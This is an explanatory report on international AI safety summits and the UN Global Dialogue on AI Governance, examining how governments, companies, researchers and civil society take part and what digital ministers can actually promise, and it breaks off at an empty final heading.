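# Ministers, civil society and experts in international AI safety forums

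## What are these forums, and who takes part?

International AI safety forums are meetings where governments discuss the risks of artificial intelligence and how to manage them. AI companies, researchers and civil society groups usually attend too. The largest began in 2023, when the United Kingdom held a summit at Bletchley Park, and other governments and the United Nations have since held their own. These meetings cannot make law, and usually end with governments endorsing a non-binding declaration. The main criticism of them, made by Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, is that civil society groups are increasingly invited to speak but have little influence over agendas and decisions.

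Diplomats distinguish multilateral processes, in which only governments negotiate and decide, from multistakeholder processes, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside them. Most AI forums mix the two. A minister and a campaigner may share a roundtable in the morning, and then governments alone endorse the declaration in the afternoon, so it is hard to tell from a guest list who decided what.

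The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees includes all four groups. Rwanda sent a government delegation. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, attended as a company, and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, as a research body. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI systems, belongs to civil society, meaning non-profit groups outside government and business, such as rights organisations, unions and consumer groups. International bodies such as UNESCO also attended. Official lists do not clearly separate researchers from civil society. The British list has 46 names under a joint heading for the two, but well under 46 were campaign groups, since the heading also covers bodies such as the University of Oxford and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body.

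### The summits and the UN Dialogue

The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Its purpose was to identify next steps for developing such models safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that leaders from 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. South Korea and the UK then hosted a smaller follow-up in Seoul, where leaders and ministers signed separate texts. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement a day later. The ministers' statement extended well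 beyond safety to low-power chips and greener data centres, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*.

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and made it much bigger. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed the closing statement, but the United States and the UK declined. In the statement, the signatories credit the summit with an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). India followed with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Hickok and colleagues count it as the first in a country of the Global Majority, a term for Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East that here excludes wealthy South Korea. According to a wire report in LatestLY, 92 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration. CADE's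 *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes its principles as voluntary. Switzerland will host the fifth summit, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, or UN Dialogue, is a separate forum mandated by the UN General Assembly. Its first session ended with a chair's summary, which describes the discussion and does not need the participants' agreement. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports the attendance.

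| Forum | Date | Host | Approximate attendance | Groups invited | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | UK | 150 representatives, by the UK government's count | Governments, international bodies, companies, researchers, civil society | Bletchley Declaration; chair's summary |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and UK | 21 delegations and 22 other figures at the ministers' session, as The Asia Business Daily reported | The same groups, on a shorter list | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
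| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | More than 1,000 people, by CSIS's count | The same groups, and artists | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | 600,000 attendees, as LatestLY reported | The same groups, and the general public | AI Impact Summit declaration |
| UN Dialogue, Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | United Nations | More than 3,000 people, by CADE's count | All UN member states, companies, researchers, civil society | Co-chairs' summary |
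| Geneva summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Still to come | Governments, international bodies, companies, researchers, civil society | Still to come |

The attendance figures measure different things. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) compares 600,000 participants in New Delhi with more than 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. The Bletchley figure began as a plan. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the summit, said beforehand that there would be around 100 attendees, split roughly among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, 2023), but about 150 came. For Paris, CSIS includes several dozen heads of state in its figure of 1,000, whereas the organiser's figure in China Daily was more than 1,000 from the private sector and civil society alone.

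The Indian attendance figure includes visitors to a trade fair. Akashvani News' *India AI Impact Summit & Expo provides common platform for policymakers* (2026) reported a "footfall" of over 500,000 for the summit and expo combined, a few days before the total settled at 600,000. Footfall normally means entries, so a student who came on three days may well be counted three times. The expo had more than 850 exhibitors, and Business Today (2026) describes it as a side event. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, from the Indian government's e-governance division (NeGD), puts online viewing, which is not included in the total, at over 900,000 views.

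The invited core was far smaller. The Indian Prime Minister's Office's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* announced that more than 500 "Global AI Leaders" and over 100 government representatives would attend, including more than 20 heads of state and government and about 60 ministers and vice ministers. The figure comparable to Bletchley's 150 is therefore more than 600. The announcement divides the AI leaders into chief executives and founders, academics and researchers, and a group of technology chiefs, vice-presidents and philanthropists, with no separate category for civil society.

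Participation counts differ even for the UN Dialogue. CADE reports delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Neither explains how it counted.

### The mandate of the UN Dialogue

The summits' only basis is a host's invitation, whereas the UN Dialogue has a written mandate in General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution opens the Dialogue to governments and other stakeholders to discuss international cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned". Military AI is outside the Dialogue's scope. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights and open-source software.

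In the following sections, a "shared practice" is a way of managing AI risk that participants describe, compare and recommend to one another. The official term is "best practice". The Assembly made sharing these practices a purpose of the Dialogue but set no procedure for testing or adopting them.

The resolution also sets the format. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, in a multistakeholder plenary with a high-level segment for governments. In Geneva, the governmental segment lasted two hours and the multistakeholder segment that followed lasted one hour, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, choose the main topics and draft the summary. The co-chairs for the first session were Egriselda López of El Salvador and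 Rein Tammsaar of Estonia.

The United Nations (2026) has scheduled the second session for New York in May 2027. The session's co-chairs must also hold *intergovernmental* consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. They must take other groups' contributions into account, but only governments decide what is agreed. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* classes the Dialogue as multistakeholder because non-governmental groups have a formal role, but as only "partly open" because they still face barriers to meaningful participation.

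Unlike the summits, the Dialogue has a place for every state. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, stresses in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that each government has an equal seat, whereas a summit host picks its guests. It is uncertain how long this arrangement will last. The Assembly may reconsider it during its review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement from which the Dialogue comes. Experts at a July 2026 discussion, summarised in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), pointed out that the present mandate provides for only one more session.

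The G7, the OECD and APEC also have forums that deal with AI. The G7's Hiroshima process, begun under Japan's presidency, produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and its reporting framework was updated in May 2026. The OECD's Global Partnership on AI gives governments applied research and policy guidance. IndiaAI's *Agenda* listed a meeting of the Partnership's council on the last day of the official New Delhi programme. The digital ministers of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, were scheduled to meet on digital policy and AI on 23 July 2026 under China's chairmanship, and were expected to issue a joint statement.

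### The layers of a summit

A summit consists of several meetings with different levels of access, and the leaders' session is the most restricted. On the second day at Bletchley, the prime minister was to convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement from that day lists leaders representing ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. China attended the summit but is not on the list. At the Seoul summit the leaders met online, and the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme set aside time for a limited number of participants to report on what they had done since Bletchley.

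The ministers' session brings together digital ministers, here meaning any ministers responsible for technology, digital affairs or science. Its format has varied by host. At Bletchley, the British technology secretary met foreign counterparts while the leaders' group met elsewhere. In Seoul, people from industry, academia and civil society joined the ministers, but the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) participants list has only nine names under academia and civil society. Seoul was a smaller event overall, but the number of companies and industry bodies fell less steeply than the number of academic and civil society participants, from about 40 at Bletchley to 18.

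Company roundtables give executives separate time with governments. In New Delhi, heads of state, ministers and senior figures from international institutions attended the leaders' plenary, which began around noon on 19 February. The prime minister joined a CEO roundtable from 5.30 that afternoon to discuss investment, research, supply chains and the deployment of AI systems. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes a Business Day in Paris for companies, financial institutions and investors. Companies have also used summits to announce voluntary safety commitments.

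The open programme of panels, exhibitions and research sessions takes place around these. Bletchley had nothing open to the public. Its closest equivalent was a first day of eight mixed roundtables, four on kinds of risk and four on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do. Paris opened with a day-long forum for governments, businesses, researchers, artists and journalists. According to Alanoca and Okolo, New Delhi was the first summit in the series that did not require an invitation, although disputes followed over access to its central sessions.

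Side events are held alongside a summit but outside its main programme. The Paris summit had more than 100. Those in New Delhi included AI Safety Connect and an AI governance meeting of over 400 experts that Hickok and colleagues helped to organise. CSIS wrote that in Paris everyone apart from industry and investors seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Most of the growth in attendance since 2023 has been at these outer events, away from the meetings where governments settle the declarations.

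### Four levels of participation

Urban planners have faced the same problem. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which ranked the ways city programmes in the United States involved residents on a ladder of eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to persuade residents or correct them. Arnstein classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because residents can hear and be heard but officials keep the right to decide. Residents hold some of the power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

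The following sections use a shorter scale than Arnstein's, with four levels of increasing influence: being admitted, being consulted, helping to draft and helping to decide. It omits Arnstein's top rung because none of these forums puts civil society in charge. Each level describes a group's role in a particular text or decision, so the same group can rank high on one and low on another.

A group is admitted when its members can enter the meeting and perhaps speak on a panel. It is consulted when organisers ask for its views before they settle an agenda or a text. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions in this way before the Dialogue, and over 800 people took part in contact groups ahead of the Paris summit, but no one was obliged to use their input.

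Helping to draft means working on the wording. Scientists led by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote the scientific report that countries at Bletchley agreed to support, but that report is separate from any declaration.

A group helps to decide an outcome when the text needs its agreement. Declarations need the agreement of governments, and at Bletchley one outcome, a plan for testing new AI models, also needed the agreement of companies. The chair's summary records that world leaders, AI developers and civil society representatives met on 2 November 2023, but it lists only the participating countries and companies as having agreed to the plan.

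## Why invite companies, researchers and civil society at all?

Governments could hold these meetings on their own, as they do for most trade negotiations. Supporters of inviting others give four reasons. Companies and researchers have information that officials lack, and companies must carry out much of what governments agree. People affected by AI systems know about harms that officials miss. Outside groups can also check whether governments and companies keep their promises. These reasons support inviting different groups and giving each a different amount of influence.

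### Four arguments for a mixed meeting

One reason to invite companies is the information they gain from owning the technology. A company trains a model on its own servers and learns what the model can do, and where it fails, well before any government does. Computing power is also concentrated. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) report that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have none. They want companies to take an active part in the UN Dialogue instead of just making voluntary disclosures from outside it.

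Governments struggle to build this expertise themselves. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, attribute this to the pace of innovation and AI companies' capital, which make it hard for public institutions to attract talent. They see the resulting dependence on companies as a risk to state sovereignty. A ministry that learns about AI only from firms it may have to regulate cannot easily tell when those firms are wrong or protecting their own interests, which is a good reason to invite independent researchers too.

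A summit declaration binds nobody, and a government has little power over a company based abroad, but it can ask the company to make a public promise. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. These frameworks are their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Companies have also agreed to give access for safety tests before releasing new models. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, which Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote for the research organisation GovAI a month before Paris, attributes the summits' impact to the presence of both governments and the people developing the technology.

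Harm from AI often shows up first among people who neither build nor regulate the system. A chatbot might pass its safety tests in English and then give dangerous advice in an untested language, and a local consumer group would probably hear of it before a ministry did. Sarkar (2026), in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance*, makes this case for the Global Majority, whose multilingual and very unequal societies feel many of AI's immediate effects while richer countries' priorities lead the discussion. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a January 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, also describes civil society's grassroots knowledge as valuable. Such knowledge is most useful before organisers have fixed the agenda.

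Outsiders need to check promises because insiders have little reason to announce a failure. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a tracker that civil society released after the deadline for companies' Seoul commitments passed on 10 February 2025. By its count, six firms had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Outsiders can question governments' claims in the same way. Alanoca and Okolo warn that talk of "AI sovereignty" goes unchallenged without active civil society, even where a government builds critical infrastructure on proprietary systems that it cannot audit. Much of this work depends more on published documents than on an invitation, but attending the meeting lets a group question the signatories directly.

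The four arguments do not support giving every group equal influence. A plan to test a company's models fails if the company refuses access, so the argument from implementation supports giving companies a part in decisions. Knowledge of harms is a reason to consult people, but it does not give them comparable power over the result. A group that checks whether promises are kept may even do better to stay out of the drafting, because it would otherwise be checking promises it helped to write. Hickok and colleagues want civil society to take part in setting agendas and making decisions, which requires a further argument about who has a right to shape rules that affect them. People have debated that right in internet governance for more than twenty years.

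### The model's origins in internet governance

Governments have shared international bodies with other groups for over a century. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, includes representatives of governments, employers and workers. Hofmann (2020), in *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative*, describes multistakeholder bodies as a later variation on that design, with civil society groups typically replacing unions.

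The term "multistakeholder" reached internet governance through the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. By then ICANN, a private non-profit corporation in California, managed the internet's domain names under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Delegates disagreed over whether governments or the private sector should be in charge, and the dispute stalled large parts of the negotiations. According to Hofmann, the multistakeholder idea gained support as a middle ground.

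Governments wrote the compromise into WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), usually known as the Tunis Agenda. It defines internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". The agenda's next paragraph makes those roles very unequal. Authority over public policy is "the sovereign right of States". Companies have an important role in technical and economic matters, and civil society has one "especially at community level". The agenda recognises researchers' contribution within these groups but doesn't give them a category of their own. On this report's scale of participation, the agenda guarantees non-governmental groups no more than consultation on public policy.

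The Agenda also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual conference founded in 2006 and open to all these groups. Its mandate is to discuss policy, exchange information and best practices, and, "where appropriate", make recommendations. It has no oversight function, and its results are non-binding. The General Assembly gave the UN Dialogue much the same design two decades later.

NETmundial, a meeting held in São Paulo in April 2014, then loosened the Tunis formula. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, convened it after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. Participants adopted ten principles for how to run internet governance, one of which is that groups' roles should be flexible and depend on the issue. In 2024, a follow-up meeting, NETmundial+10, turned the principles into procedure by adopting the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which consist of 13 guidelines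 and 12 process steps. Its organisers received 154 written contributions and comments from more than 700 participants.

Under the first guideline, organisers should be mindful of power inequalities between participants and give them the information, resources and skills to take part effectively. Other guidelines call for informed discussion, equal footing, respect for human rights, more than one working language, ways of resolving conflicts and practical results.

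The steps begin with defining the issue and identifying everyone it affects. Organisers then keep those people involved, share full information with them, make sure marginalised groups can take part, and help participants talk to one another. They draft a text from the discussion, consult the wider community on it, and report how they used the comments and why. All relevant groups take part in the decision, and the wider community can object if the final text goes against its interests. Organisers then set up ways to carry out the decision, hold participants to their commitments and monitor progress. A process that followed every step would give civil society a part in drafting and deciding, well beyond what the Tunis Agenda offers.

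CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024) welcomes the NETmundial+10 guidelines for rejecting a "false dichotomy" between multilateral and multistakeholder processes. The guidelines ask governments to open up their own negotiations too, by publishing timelines and recording how they weighed each contribution, including dissenting views. They are also meant for testing processes that are multistakeholder "only by their name". They are not binding, however, so a summit host can ignore them. EFF, an American digital rights group, adds that an inclusive process does not by itself validate an outcome, because some issues need no global rules.

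### Three kinds of legitimacy, applied to Paris

Political scientists use the concept of legitimacy to ask more precisely whether a process deserves support. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) explains that people who regard a government as legitimate feel obliged to follow its policies, even when those policies go against their interests and they could easily avoid punishment. Scharpf traces this belief to two sources. Input legitimacy, or "government by the people", comes from responding to what citizens want, above all through elections. Solving citizens' common problems produces output legitimacy, or "government for the people".

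In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Schmidt added a third kind, throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the process between the two, or governing "with the people". Schmidt and Wood, in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019), judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. They note that many scholars think good results can offset weak participation, or the reverse, though Scharpf doubts that strength in one can fully make up for weakness in the other. Schmidt and Wood think a good process cannot compensate for poor results or a lack of participation, while a bad process can cast doubt on both.

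The 2025 Paris summit shows that a forum can do better on one of the three kinds of legitimacy than on another. Its input legitimacy was mostly indirect, since citizens had a say only through their governments, and only where they could vote those governments out. A coalition that included two French academic institutions, Sciences Po and the ENS, tried to add to this with two public consultations, which drew more than 11,000 contributions from around the world. But the contributors were self-selected, and governments had no duty to respond to them.

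The evidence on throughput conflicts. *The AI Action Summit and beyond* describes a steering committee drawn from governments, civil society, academia and industry, and webinars that updated civil society on the planning. It also says civil society made up one third of participants. Sarkar, writing a year after the summit, records criticism that the official event had invited very few civil society and academic organisations, and even fewer from the Global Majority. The one-third figure predates the summit, so it describes a plan. The same article recommends that future hosts tell civil society groups how their input shaped the agenda, which is the part of throughput that outsiders can most easily verify.

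Dennis and colleagues set three fair tests of output before the Paris summit. It should secure the future of the series, keep the United States and China engaged at a senior level, and show progress on earlier safety commitments. The series continued in New Delhi, but the United States declined to sign the Paris closing statement, and only six of the 16 firms in the civil society tracker had fully kept their Seoul promises. Paris therefore did better at collecting views than at producing results, and on Schmidt and Wood's account, the consultations cannot make up for the weaker results.

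Scharpf's theory also suggests that the legitimacy a summit needs depends on what it decides. Policies that interfere with people's lives, liberty or property require stronger justification than policies that place little burden on anyone. A voluntary statement of principles probably needs little justification. The case for wide participation would be much stronger if a forum tried to agree on which AI systems companies may not build.

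### The case for small, closed meetings

Some specialists in AI safety want fewer participants at summits. They argue that a summit has limited time and attention, and that each new participant brings another subject. As the agenda grows, governments settle for language that offends nobody. These specialists think the most urgent problem is severe risk from the most capable models, and that only a few states and companies can do much about it.

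The early summits give this argument some support. Dennis and colleagues credit Bletchley and Seoul with producing safety commitments from leading companies, the international scientific report and a network of government AI safety institutes, all within about a year. They think the narrow focus may have saved years over building a conventional institution, and warn that a broader scope could draw attention away from safety. They consider the UN useful for dialogue but poorly suited to working out detailed technical agreements between major powers. *The minilateral moment is passing*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues more generally that broad institutions draw legitimacy from participation, while small groups are effective because of "a logic of exclusion".

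The later summits did drift from safety. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) says that membership has "bloated" and that safety now competes with promises to spread more powerful AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) likewise finds that the New Delhi summit moved the agenda towards adoption and development. In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, an organiser, Singh, denies that the summit lacks focus, calls its agenda "quite wide and comprehensive" and insists that it still includes the safety of frontier models. One working group, led by Brazil and Japan, was preparing a shared collection of tools for evaluating AI systems. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* suggests that a more targeted approach to security risks might be more practical.

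But this argument treats the number of subjects and the number of guests as one choice, when a host could invite many people to discuss one subject. Campaign groups attended Bletchley, the model for a focused summit. A small meeting can also neglect safety. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that G7 leaders meeting in Alberta had mostly left frontier AI off their agenda, although the G7 had earlier pioneered a code of conduct for its developers. A year later at Évian, according to Tanner and colleagues, the G7 brought the heads of frontier AI companies to the leaders' table. The group was just as small both times, and the difference was what the leaders chose to discuss.

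The size of a forum doesn't determine which countries sign its statements, either. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but later endorsed the declaration from New Delhi, a far larger event, though perhaps because the declaration was voluntary and required little of it. Small groups also tend to widen their scope. The Lowy Institute gives the example of the G20, which leaders conceived as a focused forum on the 2008 financial crisis and which now covers topics from health security to AI.

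The harder objection concerns those who are excluded. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that existing international AI governance initiatives leave out, and argue that rules made in a club would reflect the power of its members. The excluded countries will still use the technology and be affected by its failures. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, from July 2026, proposes a two-track compromise so that wide public engagement does not take away from policy work. In the original plan, a core group deals with advanced AI while a broader meeting takes up other subjects. That would keep other subjects from crowding out advanced AI, but it could also permanently keep civil society at a distance from the main decisions, unless the core group had seats for people from outside government and industry.

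### The case for governments alone

Other critics would keep the wide membership but admit only states. They argue that voters can remove a government but not a company, which answers to its shareholders, or a campaign group, which answers to its members or funders. In their view, giving all three a say in public rules weakens the only one that citizens control. Scharpf's account of national democracies partly supports this argument, because even independent central banks and regulators work under laws that elected politicians can change. No such check exists on an AI company at an international summit.

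Carr's *Power Plays in Global Internet Governance* (2015) presents this case with some sympathy. Countries disagree about privacy, free expression and intellectual property, and states remain responsible for protecting their own citizens' interests. The business seats can also be very unrepresentative. When an international business body proposed five people for a committee connected with the 2014 NETmundial meeting, all five were Americans working for US companies. The Transnational Institute's *The true stakes* goes further, calling the multistakeholder model "largely undemocratic" because professional representatives of commercial and political interests dominate it.

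Many governments share this preference. At a 2012 UN telecommunications conference in Dubai, 89 countries voted for new regulations that the United States had attacked as a UN takeover of the internet, and 55 sided with the United States. Carr also warns that governments that feel powerless in a mixed system may wall off their national networks instead.

The argument's weakness is that many governments do not answer to voters in any meaningful way. Observer Research Foundation's *Under the UN's Shadow* attributes the multilateral vision to states that want more sovereign control, both to restrict access to information and to favour their own companies. A dissident whose government uses AI for surveillance gains nothing from having that government as their only representative. Even in democracies, voters have only a weak link to these forums, because a non-binding declaration does not need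 parliament's approval. Excluding companies would not end their influence, because ministers would still need their information and cooperation and would seek both in private.

Governments can reasonably insist on making the final decision about public policy, as they did in Tunis, and still consult others, publish drafts and explain which comments they rejected.

### The charge that the language hides unequal power

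Carr and Hofmann mainly ask what people gain by using the word "multistakeholder", rather than who should be invited. The Global Commission on Internet Governance, quoted in Global Partners Digital's *New study published on multistakeholder governance*, described the ideal as a model in which affected people can take part in decisions and "no single interest can unilaterally capture control". Both scholars find that practice falls well short of this ideal.

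Carr draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who held that dominant groups rule largely by winning consent. Carr argues that the US government and large American companies set up the arrangements for internet governance and benefited from them, while civil society's presence made it look as if everyone had agreed to the results. One academic inventory of internet governance lists 44 tasks, and civil society leads none of them. Participation is also skewed because international travel is expensive. Of 60 organisations in a civil society planning meeting before NETmundial in 2014, more than two-thirds came from the West or from Brazil, the host. They made net neutrality a priority and felt afterwards that they had made no progress on it. Carr worries that such involvement placates people who demand change without limiting anyone's power.

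Hofmann asks why the model remains popular despite poor results. Its supporters promise global representation, more democratic policymaking and better outcomes, but most of the case studies Hofmann reviewed report disappointment. ICANN's policy process has at least 15 steps with repeated public comment, after which its board decides, advised by its staff. The IGF has spent much of its energy deciding who belongs in which category, because categories determine seats on committees and panels. By 2020 no study had measured the IGF's impact. Hofmann concludes that the model's credibility comes from the appeal of its aims, and that participation has become an end in itself.

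This critique is the most serious of the three for AI forums, because the imbalance is probably greater than it was for the internet. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro point out that the internet grew slowly, mainly on public infrastructure and with open standards, whereas private companies are building AI quickly on their own infrastructure. AI companies therefore have more to offer governments at a summit than internet companies did, while campaign groups have no more to offer than before.

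Neither scholar recommends returning to forums of governments alone. Carr accepts that mixed participation brings in expertise and a wider range of interests, and wants a representative civil society with a meaningful role. Hofmann expects that if this story faded another would replace it, and asks researchers to study it more critically. Their evidence comes from internet bodies, so finding out whether civil society changes what AI summits agree requires examining the summits' own texts and decisions. The São Paulo guidelines address part of the criticism by recognising that participants have unequal power and requiring organisers to give reasons for what they accept or reject. If a host published those reasons, it would be much harder to present attendance as influence.

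## What do digital ministers do at these meetings?

Only governments endorse the declarations, and at most of these meetings digital ministers do so on their behalf. Countries assign this job to different departments. South Korea gives it to its minister of science and ICT, and China to its industry minister. In Finland, the transport and communications ministry handles the subject, as Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* shows.

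### What a digital minister can promise

A digital minister usually controls the domestic bodies that would have to carry out a promise on AI safety. Around the time of the Seoul summit, the UK announced that its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, would open an office in San Francisco (UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024*). The UK also offered grants for research on how societies can withstand the effects of AI, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. Ministers can often fund such measures from an existing budget, which makes them easy to announce at a summit. They have less control over regulators. Many data protection and competition authorities are independent by law, so a minister can propose new powers for them but cannot promise how they will rule.

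Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can conclude a treaty by virtue of their office, but other ministers, including digital ministers, generally need written authority. New laws usually need a vote in parliament. Digital ministers therefore tend to sign texts with less legal force than treaties or laws. In November 2026 the UK and Norway agreed a "statement of intent" on computing capacity, defence, AI security and international governance, which the Cabinet Office published jointly with the minister Kanishka Narayan (UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

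Such promises also may not outlast the government that makes them. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, co-chaired the ministers' session in Seoul on the same day that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called a general election, which their party lost six weeks later.

Digital ministers handle only part of their own government's work on AI safety. When the G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026, the French chair listed four existing G7 channels that deal with the security of advanced AI: one for digital policy, one for national cybersecurity agencies, one for financial supervisors and one for foreign ministries (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). The ministers discussed a high-level group to connect these channels, but did not decide to create it.

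The largest requests go to heads of government. At the UN's special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). If that framework were a treaty, digital ministers could supply expertise but could not conclude the treaty on their own authority. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded a call to control frontier models, but Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had made that call.

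### How officials prepare the text

Officials have normally written most of the declaration by the time ministers arrive. The host's civil servants circulate a draft, other governments send back changes, and the drafters keep disputed words in square brackets until one side concedes. In the older forums, permanent working groups do much of this work. APEC has two for digital policy, one on telecommunications and one on the digital economy, and its ministers thank both in their statements.

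Officials had almost certainly done the same in Seoul, given the timing. The ministers' session ran from 2.20 to 5.40 in the afternoon, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. In that time, 21 delegations and 22 other guests had two broad subjects to discuss. The ministers adopted a statement of several pages the same day, which they could not have negotiated line by line. The Korean science ministry had also announced safety, innovation and inclusivity as the summit's three goals before the ministers met.

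Ministers can still settle the last disputed phrases, and each decides whether to sign. They can also choose a weaker kind of text, such as the chair's statement that ended the G7 meeting in October 2026. It said ministers "were able to consider" several options, which commits no government to any of them. Ministers spend much of their remaining time in bilateral meetings. In Seoul, for example, Japan's representative met a German state secretary to discuss the G7's Hiroshima process.

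A speech at the ministers' session therefore probably comes too late for a campaign group to change the declaration. The group would need to persuade the officials some weeks earlier.

### The Seoul session of 22 May 2024

Donelan co-chaired the meeting with Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's minister of science and ICT. They met the delegations at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a state-funded research centre, the day after the leaders spoke for an hour and a half by video link. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, had a smaller role. He hosted the welcome reception and opened a parallel conference, the AI Global Forum (Cho (2024), in *Opening Remarks*).

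The UK billed the session as a meeting of "Digital Ministers" (UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*), but Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, Nishida Shoji. In the first part, on safety, participants presented their national safety institutes and discussed the interim international scientific report on AI risks. Nishida introduced Japan's three-month-old institute and said it would work with partners on a common standard for assessing risk. The second part dealt with wider harms, including energy use, job losses, disinformation and bias.

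Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) names Jason Kwon of OpenAI and Tom Lue of Google DeepMind among the 22 guests from companies, universities and civil society. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists ten companies at the session, and Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* adds an eleventh, LG AI Research. If each company sent at least one person, academics and civil society had at most half of the 22 places.

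Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, though only 21 delegations attended the meeting. According to the Japanese ministry's list of participants, the delegations came from 19 governments, the European Commission and the United Nations. China and the UN did not sign, which leaves 18 countries and the EU. Nine more countries signed without appearing on the list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria.

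Italy had joined the leaders' text the night before, but the other eight are missing even from the British list of participants for the whole summit. They apparently endorsed the statement from home, unless they sent staff whom neither host recorded. The British programme's figure of 30 countries represented at the session seems to be the number of countries working on the scientific report.

The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to who took part in the discussion. Kenya and Nigeria signed the statement, giving it a broader geographical base than the leaders' text, but neither seems to have had a minister at the discussion. China's representatives discussed AI safety with the others but did not endorse the statement. British officials said they looked forward to "continued engagement" and did not explain why China had not signed.

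### What the signatories promised

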